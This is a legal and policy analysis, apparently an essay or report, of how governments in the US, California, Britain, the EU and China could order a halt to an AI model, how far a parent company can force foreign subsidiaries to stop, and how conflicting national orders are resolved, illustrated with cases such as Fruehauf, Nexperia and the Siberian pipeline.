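California officials could order an immediate shutdown, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and cap the use of AI to design its successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). They could order a shutdown only with compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, UA.News reports. The order would stay in force during court review, but the developer could ask for a temporary injunction. Officials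 would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat.

California would step in only when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Companies would work with their cloud providers on shutdown plans for training runs and autonomous agents, and independent technical bodies would test the plans. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan notes that the state's report admits it would be difficult to disable a model already running on independent servers elsewhere. California could still act against a company in San Francisco, but not against someone in another country who had downloaded the weights.

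California's plan might also conflict with federal law. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, but it does not list shutdown orders. California could therefore keep its power to order a shutdown but lose the audits officials were supposed to use in deciding when to order one. A developer would probably also argue that a state cannot halt a model that the federal government, fully aware of the risks, has decided to leave running.

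None of this is in force. *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 26 November that Governor Newsom was pushing for quick action. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December. Newsom leaves office in January, but Al Bayan reports that his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has said he intends to work with the legislature on the recommendations.

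### Britain

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, already in force, lets the British government make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security in the United Kingdom. Damage to human welfare includes loss of life and disruption to energy, money or communications. The emergency must have happened, be happening or be about to happen, the regulations must be urgently needed, and existing law must be too slow or too weak to deal with it.

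The King makes the regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if that process would cause serious delay. They can prohibit specified activities and allow property to be confiscated or destroyed. Parliament must approve them within seven days of receiving them, and they lapse after 30 days, though the government can make new ones. The maximum prison sentence for an offence under them is three months.

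If a model were attacking the electricity grid, ministers could probably use these regulations to close a British data centre and order Calder's London scientists to stop working on it. They would struggle to justify the same action against a model in training that might become dangerous next year. The regulations must apply to a part or region of the United Kingdom, so they give ministers no direct control over a parent company or a data centre abroad. Ministers did not use this power even during the Covid-19 pandemic, so they would probably be reluctant to use it against a software company.

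In October 2026 the British government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would apply to AI companies anywhere in the world. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes broad powers to inspect companies, test their platforms and require developers to test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. A developer could be covered by the bill as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model.

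The powers that Smith lists are not halt orders. But the bill, as ministers introduced it in 2025, also let them direct regulated organisations to deal with threats to national security, which could include isolating a risky system. Such a direction to an energy company might stop it using Calder's model without affecting anyone else's access. Whether ministers could direct Calder Inc. itself in the same way would depend on how the final Act combined this power with those Smith lists.

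Smith opposes the clause and complains that it lacked scrutiny because the government introduced it at the last stage for substantive amendments. She also cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. Smith blames regulation. Whatever the cause, a British government has limited leverage when it threatens to shut a foreign developer out of its market, because developers sometimes choose to keep their models out anyway.

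### The European Union

The EU has the clearest power to remove a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) from its market. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model for compliance or systemic risks and demand access to it, including its source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it.

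Since 2 August 2026, Article 101 has allowed the Commission to fine a developer that does not comply with a request under Article 93. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Calder's group earned €20 billion a year, the fine could reach €600 million. An Article 93 request therefore works much like a halt order, although it lacks the daily fines and prison terms of the American bills.

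The AI Act covers developers wherever they are established, but only when they place a model on the EU market. It excludes research, testing and development before that point. If Calder trained a model in Texas and never offered it in Europe, directly or inside another product, the Commission could not use Article 93 to stop it. The same is generally true if Calder trained the model in Norway and used it only inside the company. (Norway is not an EU member, though it adopts much EU market law through a separate agreement.)

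The Act's preamble suggests that a model a developer uses internally can count as being on the market if it is essential to a product or service for other people, or if its use affects the rights of people in the EU. Calder could not avoid the Act just by running a European customer-service product on its model instead of releasing the model itself. But an unreleased model that only helps Calder's engineers would normally fall outside the Act. This gap matters because some of the most capable models are used internally for months.

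Even when Article 93 applies, a developer can withdraw a model from the European market without deleting it. Calder Ireland would stop selling access, but Calder Inc. could keep serving Americans.

### China

China's 2023 interim rules on generative AI apply to services for the public in mainland China. Authorities can order a provider to correct violations, and can suspend its service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. The Cyberspace Administration of China can have services from abroad blocked. The rules do not cover research or internal use unless the company offers the service to the Chinese public.

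Technology export law can affect a foreign parent much more. China lets some technologies be exported freely, requires a licence for others, and bans the export of the rest. In August 2020 the Chinese government added technology for personalised recommendations to the licence list while the Trump administration was trying to force ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. It gained a say over the sale without issuing any order to the American buyers.

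China could use the same approach against an AI developer with researchers in Shanghai and a parent company elsewhere. If the researchers' work fell within the restricted list, they would need a licence to send it to the parent. China could therefore hold up part of the group's research, but it would have no control over weights already abroad. This closely resembles the American rule that Calder Inc. would need a licence to share a controlled model with Calder Research.

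### The powers compared

In the table, "reach abroad" means everyone the law claims to bind, which is often more people than the government could actually punish.

| Power | Who decides | Trigger | What it can stop | Reach abroad | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Commerce Department | National security or foreign policy concern | Transfers of controlled technology; access by foreigners is disputed | Exports from the US and, in some cases, later transfers abroad | Civil and criminal penalties | In force |
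| US emergency economic powers | President | Declared emergency over a threat largely from abroad | Dealings in property with a foreign interest | US companies and citizens; usually not foreign subsidiaries | 20 years in prison and $1 million for wilful violations | In force |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | Model use and user access | No nationality test; investigations abroad where lawful | $20 million a day | Bill |
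| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Development, deployment and internal use | Affiliates, successors and knowing helpers | $10 million a day; ten years in prison | Bill |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Imminent threat to over 50 people or of over $1 billion in damage | Development, deployment and internal use | Not specified in press reports | Not specified in press reports | Draft |
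| California's proposals | State officials | Imminent catastrophic threat or serious risk of losing control | Models, including training | Mainly through companies present in California | Not yet set | Recommendations |
| UK emergency regulations | The King on ministers' advice, or a senior minister | Urgent threat of serious damage in the UK | Specified activities and use of property | None directly | Three months in prison | Power in force |
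| UK cyber bill's AI clause | Ministers | Not specified in press reports | Reported powers cover inspection and testing | AI companies anywhere | Sanctions | Government amendment, October 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 92, 93 and 101 | European Commission | Non-compliance or serious systemic risk | Availability on the EU market | Any developer that places a model on that market | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force |
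| China's generative AI rules | Cyberspace Administration and other regulators | Breach of Chinese rules | Services to the public in mainland China | Blocking of foreign services | Suspension, plus penalties under other laws | In force |
| China's technology export rules | Commerce and technology ministries | Technology on the restricted or prohibited list | Transfers out of China, including to a parent | Foreign recipients indirectly | Fines, confiscated income and possible prosecution | In force |

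## Must a foreign subsidiary obey its parent's instruction to stop?

A subsidiary has no general legal duty to obey its parent. Its directors answer to local law and to the subsidiary's own constitution. They nearly always follow the parent's instructions anyway, because the parent owns the shares and can replace them. The parent can lose this control if a local court takes it away, as a French court did in 1965, or if local managers hold on to what the business needs to run. Both have happened at the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia since September 2025.

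An American order that bound only Calder Inc. would therefore not stop the scientists at Calder Research in London unless Calder Inc. found a way to make them stop.

### What British directors owe, and to whom

The Companies Act 2006 sets out the duties of British directors. Under section 171, directors must follow the company's constitution, chiefly its articles of association (the rules for running it), and use the powers it gives them only for their intended purposes. Under section 172, they must act in the way they believe, in good faith, is most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders as a whole. Under section 173, they must exercise independent judgment.

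The directors of Calder Research must act in the interests of the subsidiary, not the group. But because Calder Inc. is its only shareholder, they can give a lot of weight to what Calder Inc. needs. If stopping work in London would keep the parent from being fined millions of dollars a day, they could easily decide in good faith to stop. The decision would be harder if Calder Research were close to insolvency, because they would then have to consider its creditors, who gain nothing from protecting an American parent.

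Section 173 allows directors to listen to the parent. They may follow an agreement that the company has properly made, or act as its constitution allows, but they may not carry out instructions without thinking about them. In a healthy subsidiary with one owner this duty has little force, since the company itself would normally have to sue, and the parent controls the company. Directors face a real risk if the subsidiary fails and a liquidator asks why they cancelled a profitable contract.

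### How a parent can force the issue

Shareholders can give directors a binding instruction, but only formally. Under the standard articles, which apply to a private company unless it adopts different ones, shareholders can tell the directors to do something, or not to do it, by passing a special resolution with 75% of the votes. The resolution then counts as part of the company's constitution, so section 171 obliges the directors to follow it. A parent that owns all the shares can do this in writing on the same day.

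Shareholders can also remove a director under section 168, with a simple majority at a meeting. The director has a right to be heard, and the procedure normally requires 28 days' notice. But many subsidiaries have articles that let the parent dismiss a director by letter. To act quickly, a parent could also appoint enough new directors to outvote the existing ones.

None of this allows a parent to order its subsidiary to commit a crime. If an Act of Parliament required Calder Research to keep a safety test running, a resolution from Calder Inc. would not excuse the subsidiary's directors for stopping it.

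In Germany, whether a subsidiary must obey its parent depends on the type of company. The managers of a GmbH, a private limited company, must follow lawful instructions from its shareholders, even on daily business. The management board of an AG, a stock corporation, runs the company on its own responsibility, and normally even a sole shareholder cannot give it orders. A parent can gain that power through a control agreement, which needs a three-quarters vote of the AG's shareholders and an entry in the commercial register. The parent may then give instructions that harm the AG if they serve the group, but it must cover the AG's losses.

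Without a control agreement, the parent has to work through the AG's supervisory board, which can dismiss managers only for good cause. A shareholders' vote of no confidence usually counts as good cause. If Calder had put its European scientists in a Munich AG with no control agreement, this process could delay an American halt order there for weeks.

### Fruehauf and the trailers for China

The best-known case of a court overriding a parent's instruction to stop is *Fruehauf v. Massardy*. Fruehauf-France was a French company with a majority of American shareholders. It agreed to supply trailers and other truck equipment to Berliet, a French truck maker that planned to export them to China. The United States had a total embargo on China, and the US Treasury demanded that the American group stop the sale.

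The Treasury claimed that its regulations bound foreign companies that Americans owned or controlled. *The Trading with the Enemy Act*, Corcoran's article on how these rules affected Canadian companies, says officials reportedly thought a 40% stake could amount to control if the other shares were widely spread. But Corcoran found no sign that Washington had ever tried to enforce the rules directly against a foreign company. It preferred to put pressure on the American shareholders, who were within its jurisdiction.

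The order therefore reached France as an instruction from the parent. The group company in charge of foreign operations told Fruehauf-France to end the contract. Fruehauf-France asked Berliet to agree to cancel, but Berliet refused and threatened to sue. Raoul Massardy, who ran Fruehauf-France, resigned, and he and the French minority directors took the dispute to a commercial court.

The American directors argued that the court should not interfere in the company's management on behalf of a minority. The court was more concerned about the effects of cancelling the contract. Berliet accounted for 40% of the company's exports, damages could exceed five million francs, and more than 600 French employees would lose their jobs if the company collapsed, according to Quimbee's *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy*. The court appointed a temporary administrator to run Fruehauf-France for three months and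 carry out the contract. In May 1965 the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the appointment, reasoning that a judge should put the company's interests before the personal interests of its shareholders, even those in the majority.

The Treasury then dropped the matter because it believed the Americans no longer controlled the company. The French court had therefore also protected the American parent from blame for a sale it could no longer prevent.

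Fruehauf is an unusual case, though. Corcoran describes American-owned Canadian companies that lost substantial sales to China because of the same rules, including one order for 1,000 motor vehicles. They lost these sales even though Canada resented the American rules and traded freely with China in non-strategic goods. Massardy had allies that most local managers lack: minority shareholders, fellow directors willing to sue, and an angry French customer.

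The US government loosened the rules in December 1969 by licensing most of this trade, but it still claimed the power to regulate American-owned companies abroad. It made a similar claim in 1982 over equipment for the Siberian gas pipeline.

A French judge would probably find it harder to override a halt order for an AI model. Cancelling the trailers threatened French jobs, and nobody in France thought the trailers were dangerous. If the parent wanted to stop a model because it might help someone build a biological weapon, the judge would have to consider people outside the company as well.

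### Nexperia loses its parent

Nexperia makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. Its head office is in Nijmegen, in the Netherlands, and it does much of its chip packaging in Dongguan, in southern China. The Chinese company Wingtech owns Nexperia through a Hong Kong holding company, Yuching, and Nexperia in turn owns several Chinese subsidiaries.

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used the Goods Availability Act for the first time since 1952. He accused Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, of improperly transferring assets, money, technology and knowledge to a foreign entity (Dutch government, *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act*, 2025). For a year Nexperia could not relocate operations, dismiss executives or make major strategic decisions without the government's approval (Evertiq, *Nexperia CEO suspended after Dutch intervention,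 China exports blocked*, 2025). The order covered 30 Nexperia entities worldwide (Yicai Global, *Wingtech Hasn't Fully Regained Control of Nexperia Despite Dutch Gov't Lifting Order*), including those in China, where the minister could not enforce it.

Separately, some of Nexperia's board members asked the Enterprise Chamber, a company-law division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, to intervene. On 7 October the Chamber suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with a decisive vote, and transferred all but one of Nexperia's shares to an administrator.

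Wingtech's holding company still owns its shares in Nexperia, but it no longer has a majority of the votes. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* explains that the judges left it control of one share so that it could attend shareholders' meetings and receive shareholder information. Wingtech can no longer pass resolutions or change the board, which are a parent's main tools when local directors refuse to cooperate.

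The minister suspended his order on 19 November 2025, after talks with the Chinese authorities. But the court's measures stayed in place, so Wingtech did not get Nexperia back. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation. It found indications that Zhang had changed the company's strategy without internal consultation, under the threat of upcoming sanctions, and that Nexperia had stopped keeping its agreements with the ministry. The judges said that the minister's order had played no role in their decision.

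### The Chinese unit stops listening

Nexperia was losing control of its own subsidiaries while Dutch courts were removing it from its parent's control. China banned exports of certain Nexperia products from 4 October 2025, and two weeks later the Chinese unit told its employees to follow only the unit's instructions. According to the notice quoted in The Standard's *Nexperia tells Chinese staff to ignore orders from Dutch HQ*, "everyone has the right to refuse" outside instructions, even those sent through Outlook or Teams, that have not been approved by the unit's legal representative, the person registered with Chinese authorities to act in the company's name.

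On 19 October, Nexperia's Dutch head office denied rumours that it had cut off Chinese employees' pay and system access (DigiTimes). It later accused the Chinese entities of ignoring lawful instructions, taking corporate seals without permission, opening unauthorised bank accounts and refusing to pay for the silicon wafers used to make chips (Nexperia).

Head office could still put strong pressure on the Dongguan factory, which depended on wafers from elsewhere in the group. The Chinese unit complained that the Dutch side had interrupted those shipments and damaged its production, according to *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*, an Associated Press report in The Independent. Carmakers were also affected, and Honda had to halt production of some cars. Beijing lifted its export ban after Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in late October, but the company remained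 divided.

Wingtech also claims that after 30 September 2025 the Dutch side shut down IT systems, refused to give auditors access and withheld financial data, so the auditors could not finish their work on the last quarter of the year. The claim, reported in Global Times' *Chinese court accepts Wingtech lawsuit to restore control of Nexperia assets*, comes from one side of a lawsuit. The Chinese unit kept operating in any case. Techzine's *Nexperia live blog* reported that it was producing 12-inch wafers, and Nexperia now accuses Wingtech and the Chinese companies of building a separate, competing supply chain.

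The fight has since moved to courts in both countries. In November 2026 it reached this point:

| Court | What it ordered | Threatened penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Dongguan, 2 November | Several Nexperia companies and managers must not sell or transfer shares, assets or intellectual property | 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) a day |
| The Hague, 2 November | Nexperia China must not use, within the EU, a Chinese judgment limiting Nexperia's power to enforce its intellectual property | Not specified in press reports |
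| Amsterdam, 11 November | Wingtech must not obstruct Nexperia, must withdraw the claims it filed in China in May, and must not enforce the Dongguan order | Up to €300 million in total |

ABC Color's *La china Wingtech rechaza dividir Nexperia y revela demanda de 2.000 millones* (2026) is the source for the Dongguan terms, Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026) for the terms from The Hague, and Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) for the Amsterdam terms.

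Wingtech plans to appeal against the Amsterdam order and says it has no legal effect in China. It also warned that anyone who helps to breach the Chinese order could be liable under Chinese law (Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*). That warning could matter soon, because the director and the share administrator appointed in Amsterdam want to find out whether investors would buy a stake in Nexperia, possibly a majority (ANP's *Nexperia peilt interesse in verkoop van aandelen*). A sale that Dutch judges allowed might breach the order from Dongguan.

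The court-appointed managers have also proposed splitting the group, with Wingtech keeping the Chinese business and outside investors taking majority control of the rest. Wingtech rejected this as expropriation, although the group already works more or less this way.

Nexperia is a better guide than Fruehauf to how a parent can lose authority over a foreign subsidiary today, but it is also an imperfect match for an AI halt. The Dutch minister wanted production to continue, and the Chinese unit had government backing and a factory whose machines head office could not switch off from Nijmegen.

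### Seals, passwords and staff

It took almost two years to remove the chief executive of Arm China, a joint venture between Chinese investors and the British chip designer Arm, which owned slightly less than half. The venture's board voted seven to one to dismiss him in June 2020, but the chief executive, Allen Wu, was still the registered legal representative and had the company seal, a stamp that Chinese businesses use to make documents binding. Without the seal and the registration, the board struggled to act in the company's name, and most employees carried on working under Wu. The board regained control only in 2022, after the authorities in Shenzhen registered a new legal representative.

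British companies don't depend on seals in this way. In an AI developer, the closest equivalents are the administrator accounts that control who can log in, the encryption keys and the copies of the model weights. A parent that holds these can stop most of the work without anyone's agreement. If engineers at the subsidiary hold them, the parent may have no access to the systems even if it wins every vote.

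### What Calder Inc. could do about London

If the US government ordered Calder Inc. to stop developing a model everywhere, the company would first ask the directors of Calder Research to stop. They would probably agree, and any Americans among them would have a personal reason to. Corcoran warned that US residents who served as directors of foreign companies could face prosecution under the China embargo even when the company had a licence to trade.

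If the directors refused, Calder Inc. could pass a special resolution that night, assuming that Calder Research uses the standard articles, and start replacing the board. It would not have to wait for this, though. The scientists work by logging in to machines in Texas and Norway, and if Calder Inc. controls the accounts, it can revoke the logins within minutes. Company law does not require it to ask the London directors before cutting off access to its own weights.

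If Calder Research has a contract entitling it to that access, cutting off the access could be a breach. Its directors would be unlikely to sue while Calder Inc. could replace them, but an insolvency practitioner might sue later on behalf of creditors.

Cutting off Calder Research's funding would work more slowly. The company would still have to pay salaries and rent, and if it ran out of cash its directors would have to protect its creditors, perhaps by putting it into administration. The scientists might then take their expertise to a competitor. Calder Inc. would do better to switch off the machines and keep paying the scientists.

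Even with their logins revoked, the scientists could design experiments and write code on their laptops. An order covering all development would forbid that too, and Calder Inc. would need the London managers to enforce that ban. Its position would be far weaker if Calder Research had a copy of the weights and its own contract for computing power. Calder Research could then keep working after a break with head office, as the Chinese half of Nexperia could.

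A British government that wanted the work to continue would find the French method hard to copy. English courts can intervene in a solvent company when a minority shareholder shows unfair treatment, but Calder Research has no minority shareholders. The courts can also appoint an administrator when a company is insolvent or likely to become so, but a well-funded subsidiary would be neither. The government would probably need new legislation, or a government-approved board that was in place before the dispute began. The board would still need the weights and somewhere to run them.

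If Britain ordered the halt instead, the directors of Calder Research would have to obey, and a resolution from Calder Inc. telling them to continue would be no defence. But the directors have no votes in Calder Inc. and no power over its staff, so they could not stop Calder Inc. from moving the project to Texas.

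## What if obeying one state's order breaks another state's law?

A company can usually obey one government's halt order without breaking another's law, unless the other government has ordered the work to continue. In that case, an American court may excuse the company for disobeying an American halt order, but only if the foreign order was a real command, the penalty for ignoring it was serious and the company acted in good faith. Foreign courts may refuse to give an American order any effect. The courts did not settle the biggest dispute of this kind, over a Soviet gas pipeline in 1982, and President Reagan gave way after less than five months.

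### The rule in section 441

Under section 441 of the 1987 Restatement, the American summary of foreign relations law, a state generally may not require anyone to do something in another country that the law there forbids, or to refrain from something that the law there requires. The same applies if the law of the person's own country forbids or requires the act. But a state may control what foreigners do on its own territory, even if their home country has told them to do the opposite.

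Suppose the United States orders Calder Inc. to shut down a model everywhere, but Norway has ordered Calder to keep it running in the Norwegian data centre because hospitals there depend on it. Under section 441, the United States can require Calder to switch off its machines in Texas, but generally not those in Norway. If instead Norway wanted its machines stopped and the United States wanted them running, Norway would still prevail in Norway. But if Norway merely permits the model, section 441 gives Calder no protection, and the United States can order the parent company to have the Norwegian machines shut down too.

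The rule is harder to apply when people control machines from another country. If an engineer in London keeps the Norwegian machines running, Britain and Norway could each argue that the act takes place on its territory.

Section 441 is also weaker than it looks. The Restatement's newer edition treats foreign sovereign compulsion, the defence that another state's law forced the conduct, as part of American law and not as a requirement of international law. Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Foreign State Compulsion* explains that a judge first asks whether the American statute allows the defence. Congress wrote such an exception into its ban on employment discrimination, for American employers whose foreign workplaces are subject to conflicting local law, and courts have read one into antitrust law. But courts would probably not read a broad exception into the law against joining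 foreign boycotts, because Congress passed that law to counter foreign demands.

A halt statute that didn't mention foreign orders would leave this question to the courts. The government would argue that Congress can't have meant to let a foreign ministry keep a dangerous model running. Calder would reply that Congress can't have meant to punish people for obeying the law of the country they work in. Congress could avoid the argument by stating in the statute whether a conflicting foreign order excuses noncompliance.

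### What counts as compulsion

American courts have long distinguished between conduct that a foreign government orders and conduct that it only approves. In 1962 the Supreme Court considered a claim that Union Carbide had shut a rival out of the Canadian market for vanadium, a metal used in steel. Canada had put Union Carbide in charge of importing vanadium oxide, but no Canadian law required it to discriminate, so the company had no defence. A New York court rejected the same defence for a Swiss watch cartel that the Swiss government had approved.

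By contrast, a federal court in Delaware accepted the compulsion defence in 1970. Venezuela had forbidden oil companies to sell to a particular refiner, which then sued them in the United States for refusing to deal with it. The judge reasoned that without the defence, American firms abroad would have to choose which of the two countries to do business in. Wallace and Griffin, in *The Restatement and Foreign Sovereign Compulsion*, argue that the defence rests on this fairness to the company, and that the Restatement is wrong to treat the defence as mainly about a clash between governments.

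In *Hartford Fire*, British law allowed the reinsurers' conduct but did not require it, and the majority declined to weigh British interests against American ones. The federal appeals court in New York has since limited this form of comity, or judicial restraint, to true conflicts, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *DOJ Argues Against Turnover of Argentina’s Assets*.

A foreign government may not have to pass a law to compel a company. In 1988 the US Justice Department accepted that losing "specific substantial benefits" could count as compulsion in antitrust cases. If Norway threatened to cancel Calder's electricity allocation unless the model stayed on, Calder might have a defence. But the department would not accept the defence for conduct wholly or primarily in the United States, so the same threat would not excuse Calder for running machines in Texas.

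*Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958) is the leading case on when a foreign government's order excuses a party from complying with a US court's order. A Swiss company sued to recover assets that the US government had seized as enemy property in the Second World War. The trial judge ordered it to produce Swiss bank records, but the Swiss government stopped it from handing over some of them. The judge accepted that the company had tried in good faith to comply, but still dismissed its claim.

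The Supreme Court reversed the dismissal because the company had neither caused the obstacle nor been able to remove it. Fear of criminal prosecution, the Court held, was "a weighty excuse". But the company did not escape all the consequences, because the trial court could still assume that the missing records would have hurt its case. By analogy, a judge might cancel Calder's daily fines for leaving the Norwegian machines on and still enforce the halt in Texas. (Swiss secrecy came up again in the UBS dispute of 2009, which the two governments settled between themselves.)

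Later courts have asked how likely the foreign punishment is. Arab Bank had disclosed records in other cases without being prosecuted, so in 2013 it failed to persuade a New York appeals court that the risk was serious. A Chinese company lost in 1992 after it fought a disclosure order for months before mentioning Chinese law. It then did not ask the Chinese government for permission to comply.

Wallace and Griffin add that a company may lose the defence if it lobbied for the foreign order. Calder's lawyers need Norway's command in clear written terms, but requesting one could look like an attempt to manufacture an excuse. The safest course is probably to ask Norway for permission to shut down and keep a record of its refusal.

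A company may also have to prove what the foreign law requires, even when the foreign government backs its account. In 2005, American buyers sued Chinese vitamin C makers for fixing export prices and volumes. The makers said Chinese law required them to, and China's commerce ministry confirmed this in a brief. The trial court didn't accept the ministry's account, partly because China had told the World Trade Organization that it no longer controlled vitamin C exports. In 2013 a jury found against the makers, and the court entered judgment for about $147 million.

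An appeals court threw out the judgment in 2016, ruling that American judges had to accept a foreign government's reasonable account of its own law. In 2018 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that judges must give such statements "respectful consideration" but may look at other evidence, including whether the government has said something different elsewhere.

The appeals court then studied the Chinese rules itself and decided in August 2021, by two votes to one, that they had required the makers to fix prices. The makers could not have obeyed both countries' laws, and they were Chinese companies acting in China, so the court ordered the trial judge to dismiss the case. It had taken sixteen years to establish what the Chinese rules required. A developer with a training run in progress could not wait that long, so the wording of the foreign order matters a great deal.

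### How would a judge weigh the two governments' interests?

When an American order conflicts with foreign law, a judge may use comity to decide how far to enforce the order. Judges usually start from a case that began with a plane crash in Iowa in 1980. The injured people sued the French state-owned manufacturers and asked for documents. The manufacturers replied that French criminal law barred them from supplying evidence for foreign lawsuits except through the procedures of an international treaty.

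In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. U.S. District Court* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the treaty was optional and that the French statute did not take away an American judge's power to order the documents produced. It declined to set a general rule but listed five relevant factors. The factors concern evidence, but each has a rough equivalent for a halt order. The table applies them to the American order to shut down Calder's model in Norway.

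| Factor for a document request | Equivalent for the halt |
|---|---|
| How important the documents are to the case | How much danger the Norwegian copy adds |
| How specific the request is | Whether the order covers one model or all of Calder's work |
| Whether the information came from the United States | Whether Calder trained the model there |
| Whether there is another way to get the information | Whether Norway would act itself, or cutting the model off from the internet would be enough |
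| Which country's important interests would suffer | American safety compared with Norway's hospitals |

A narrow order against a model trained in Texas that had begun attacking computers would do well on this test. An order like the one Anthropic received in June would do worse, because that order covered every foreigner, and less capable models could reproduce much of what worried officials. The fourth factor would often be decisive. If the hospitals could use the model on an isolated network, a judge could protect both countries' interests.

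Judges probably would not apply the test evenly to a halt order. Four justices in *Aérospatiale* warned that judges have little experience of foreign legal systems and tend to favour their own country's interests. That tendency would be stronger if the government claimed that thousands of lives were at risk. Congress can also set its own rules for comity, as it did for some data demands in the CLOUD Act.

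Timing might matter more than any of the factors. Because the FRONTIER Act would let courts suspend a provisional order only on a constitutional claim, Calder would have to wait to make an ordinary comity argument. But the Supreme Court suggested in *Rogers* that the constitutional right to due process may sometimes require the compulsion defence. Calder could therefore try to raise a constitutional objection based on Norway's order at once, though it is hard to predict whether a court would agree.

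### The Siberian pipeline

In the early 1980s, Western European companies had contracts to supply equipment for a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to their countries. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan blamed Moscow and stopped American companies from exporting oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 he extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that used American technology.

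The ban hit three companies that built turbines with General Electric technology: John Brown in Britain, AEG-Kanis in West Germany and Nuovo Pignone in Italy. None was an American subsidiary. The United States based its claim over them on their contracts. Since the early 1950s, it had required buyers of American technology to promise to follow US rules when they resold it, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

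The European governments had not wanted the dispute, but the companies had signed their contracts months earlier and hundreds of subcontractors were relying on the orders. The Christian Science Monitor's *The pipeline quagmire* reported that Britain and France issued legal commands, while Chancellor Helmut Schmidt of West Germany made a formal request to German firms. The German firms therefore had the weakest compulsion defence, because the request did not legally bind them.

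Britain's Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 lets ministers forbid businesses in Britain to comply with foreign trade measures that damage British trading interests. Ministers must first make an order naming the measures, and can then forbid compliance. On 30 June 1982 Lord Cockfield, the trade secretary, made an order naming the American export rules. Another minister explained in a written answer to Parliament (Hansard, 1982) that this order was only a legal preliminary and did not release firms from their contracts.

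On 2 August Cockfield told the House of Lords that the embargo was "repugnant in international law" (Hansard) and that the government had ordered British companies not to comply with it. A Soviet freighter left Glasgow on 9 September with six John Brown turbines, whose rotors and blades had come from General Electric (The Christian Science Monitor's *British ignore US policy, send turbines to USSR* (1982)).

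Dresser France, a subsidiary of Dresser Industries in Dallas, had a contract for 21 compressors. Its parent told it to stop work because of the US ban. On 23 August the French government requisitioned the company's services and ordered it to deliver. Parent and subsidiary sued in Washington the same day to prevent the Commerce Department from imposing sanctions, but within days the department had banned Dresser France and the French contractor Creusot-Loire from buying any American goods or services.

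Five years later, section 441 would describe this situation almost exactly. France required a French company to act in France, and the United States punished the company for doing so. The requisition protected Dresser France from French penalties, but American officials did not excuse it. A compulsion defence is made to a judge, and the Commerce Department could cut off American supplies without a judge's approval.

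Officials were more careful with the company John Brown. Two members of Reagan's cabinet wanted to bar it only from American oil and gas products, because a full ban could ruin a firm in a friendly country (Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers).

Sensor Nederland, an American-owned Dutch company, had agreed to sell 2,400 strings of geophones, devices that detect vibrations in the ground, to a French buyer for delivery to the Soviet Union. It then refused to deliver them because of the American ban, and the buyer sued in The Hague. The judge in *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1982) found that international law gave the United States no authority over the sale.

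Sensor was a Dutch company despite its American owners, so the United States could not regulate it as one of its nationals. The sale did not threaten American security in the way international law requires, and it had no direct harmful effect on American territory. On 17 September the judge ordered Sensor to deliver or pay a daily penalty. A private contract and an unsympathetic judge were enough to put the subsidiary in a true conflict, even though the Dutch government had issued no order.

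Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November 1982, and the pipeline went ahead. He announced that the allies had agreed on a common approach to trade with the Soviet Union, but France promptly denied having agreed to anything.

Washington lost partly because the parts it cared about were already in Europe, and General Electric could not call back rotors from a Glasgow factory. But Calder Inc. could revoke the London scientists' logins before any British minister had signed an order. A requisition like France's would therefore help Britain only if the weights, the computers and people able to run them were already in the country.

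### The European Union's blocking statute

A blocking statute forbids people or firms to comply with specified foreign laws or orders. The EU's statute, adopted in 1996, bars EU companies from obeying the foreign laws listed in its annex, chiefly American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, and prevents EU courts from recognising foreign judgments that enforce them. The European Commission can authorise a company to comply if disobeying the foreign law would seriously damage the company's interests or the EU's.

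The EU's top court first interpreted the EU blocking statute in *Bank Melli Iran v. Telekom Deutschland* (2021). Telekom supplied phone and internet services to Bank Melli's German branch. In November 2018, after the United States had put the bank back on its sanctions list, Telekom ended the contracts early without giving a reason. Telekom's parent group earned about half its turnover in the United States. The bank sued in Germany.

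The EU's ban on complying with certain American sanctions applies even without a specific order from an American authority, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-124/20 Bank Melli Iran* (2021), and a customer can rely on the ban in a private lawsuit. A company can normally end a contract without explaining why, but if the evidence suggests that it did so to obey those sanctions, it must prove that it had another reason.

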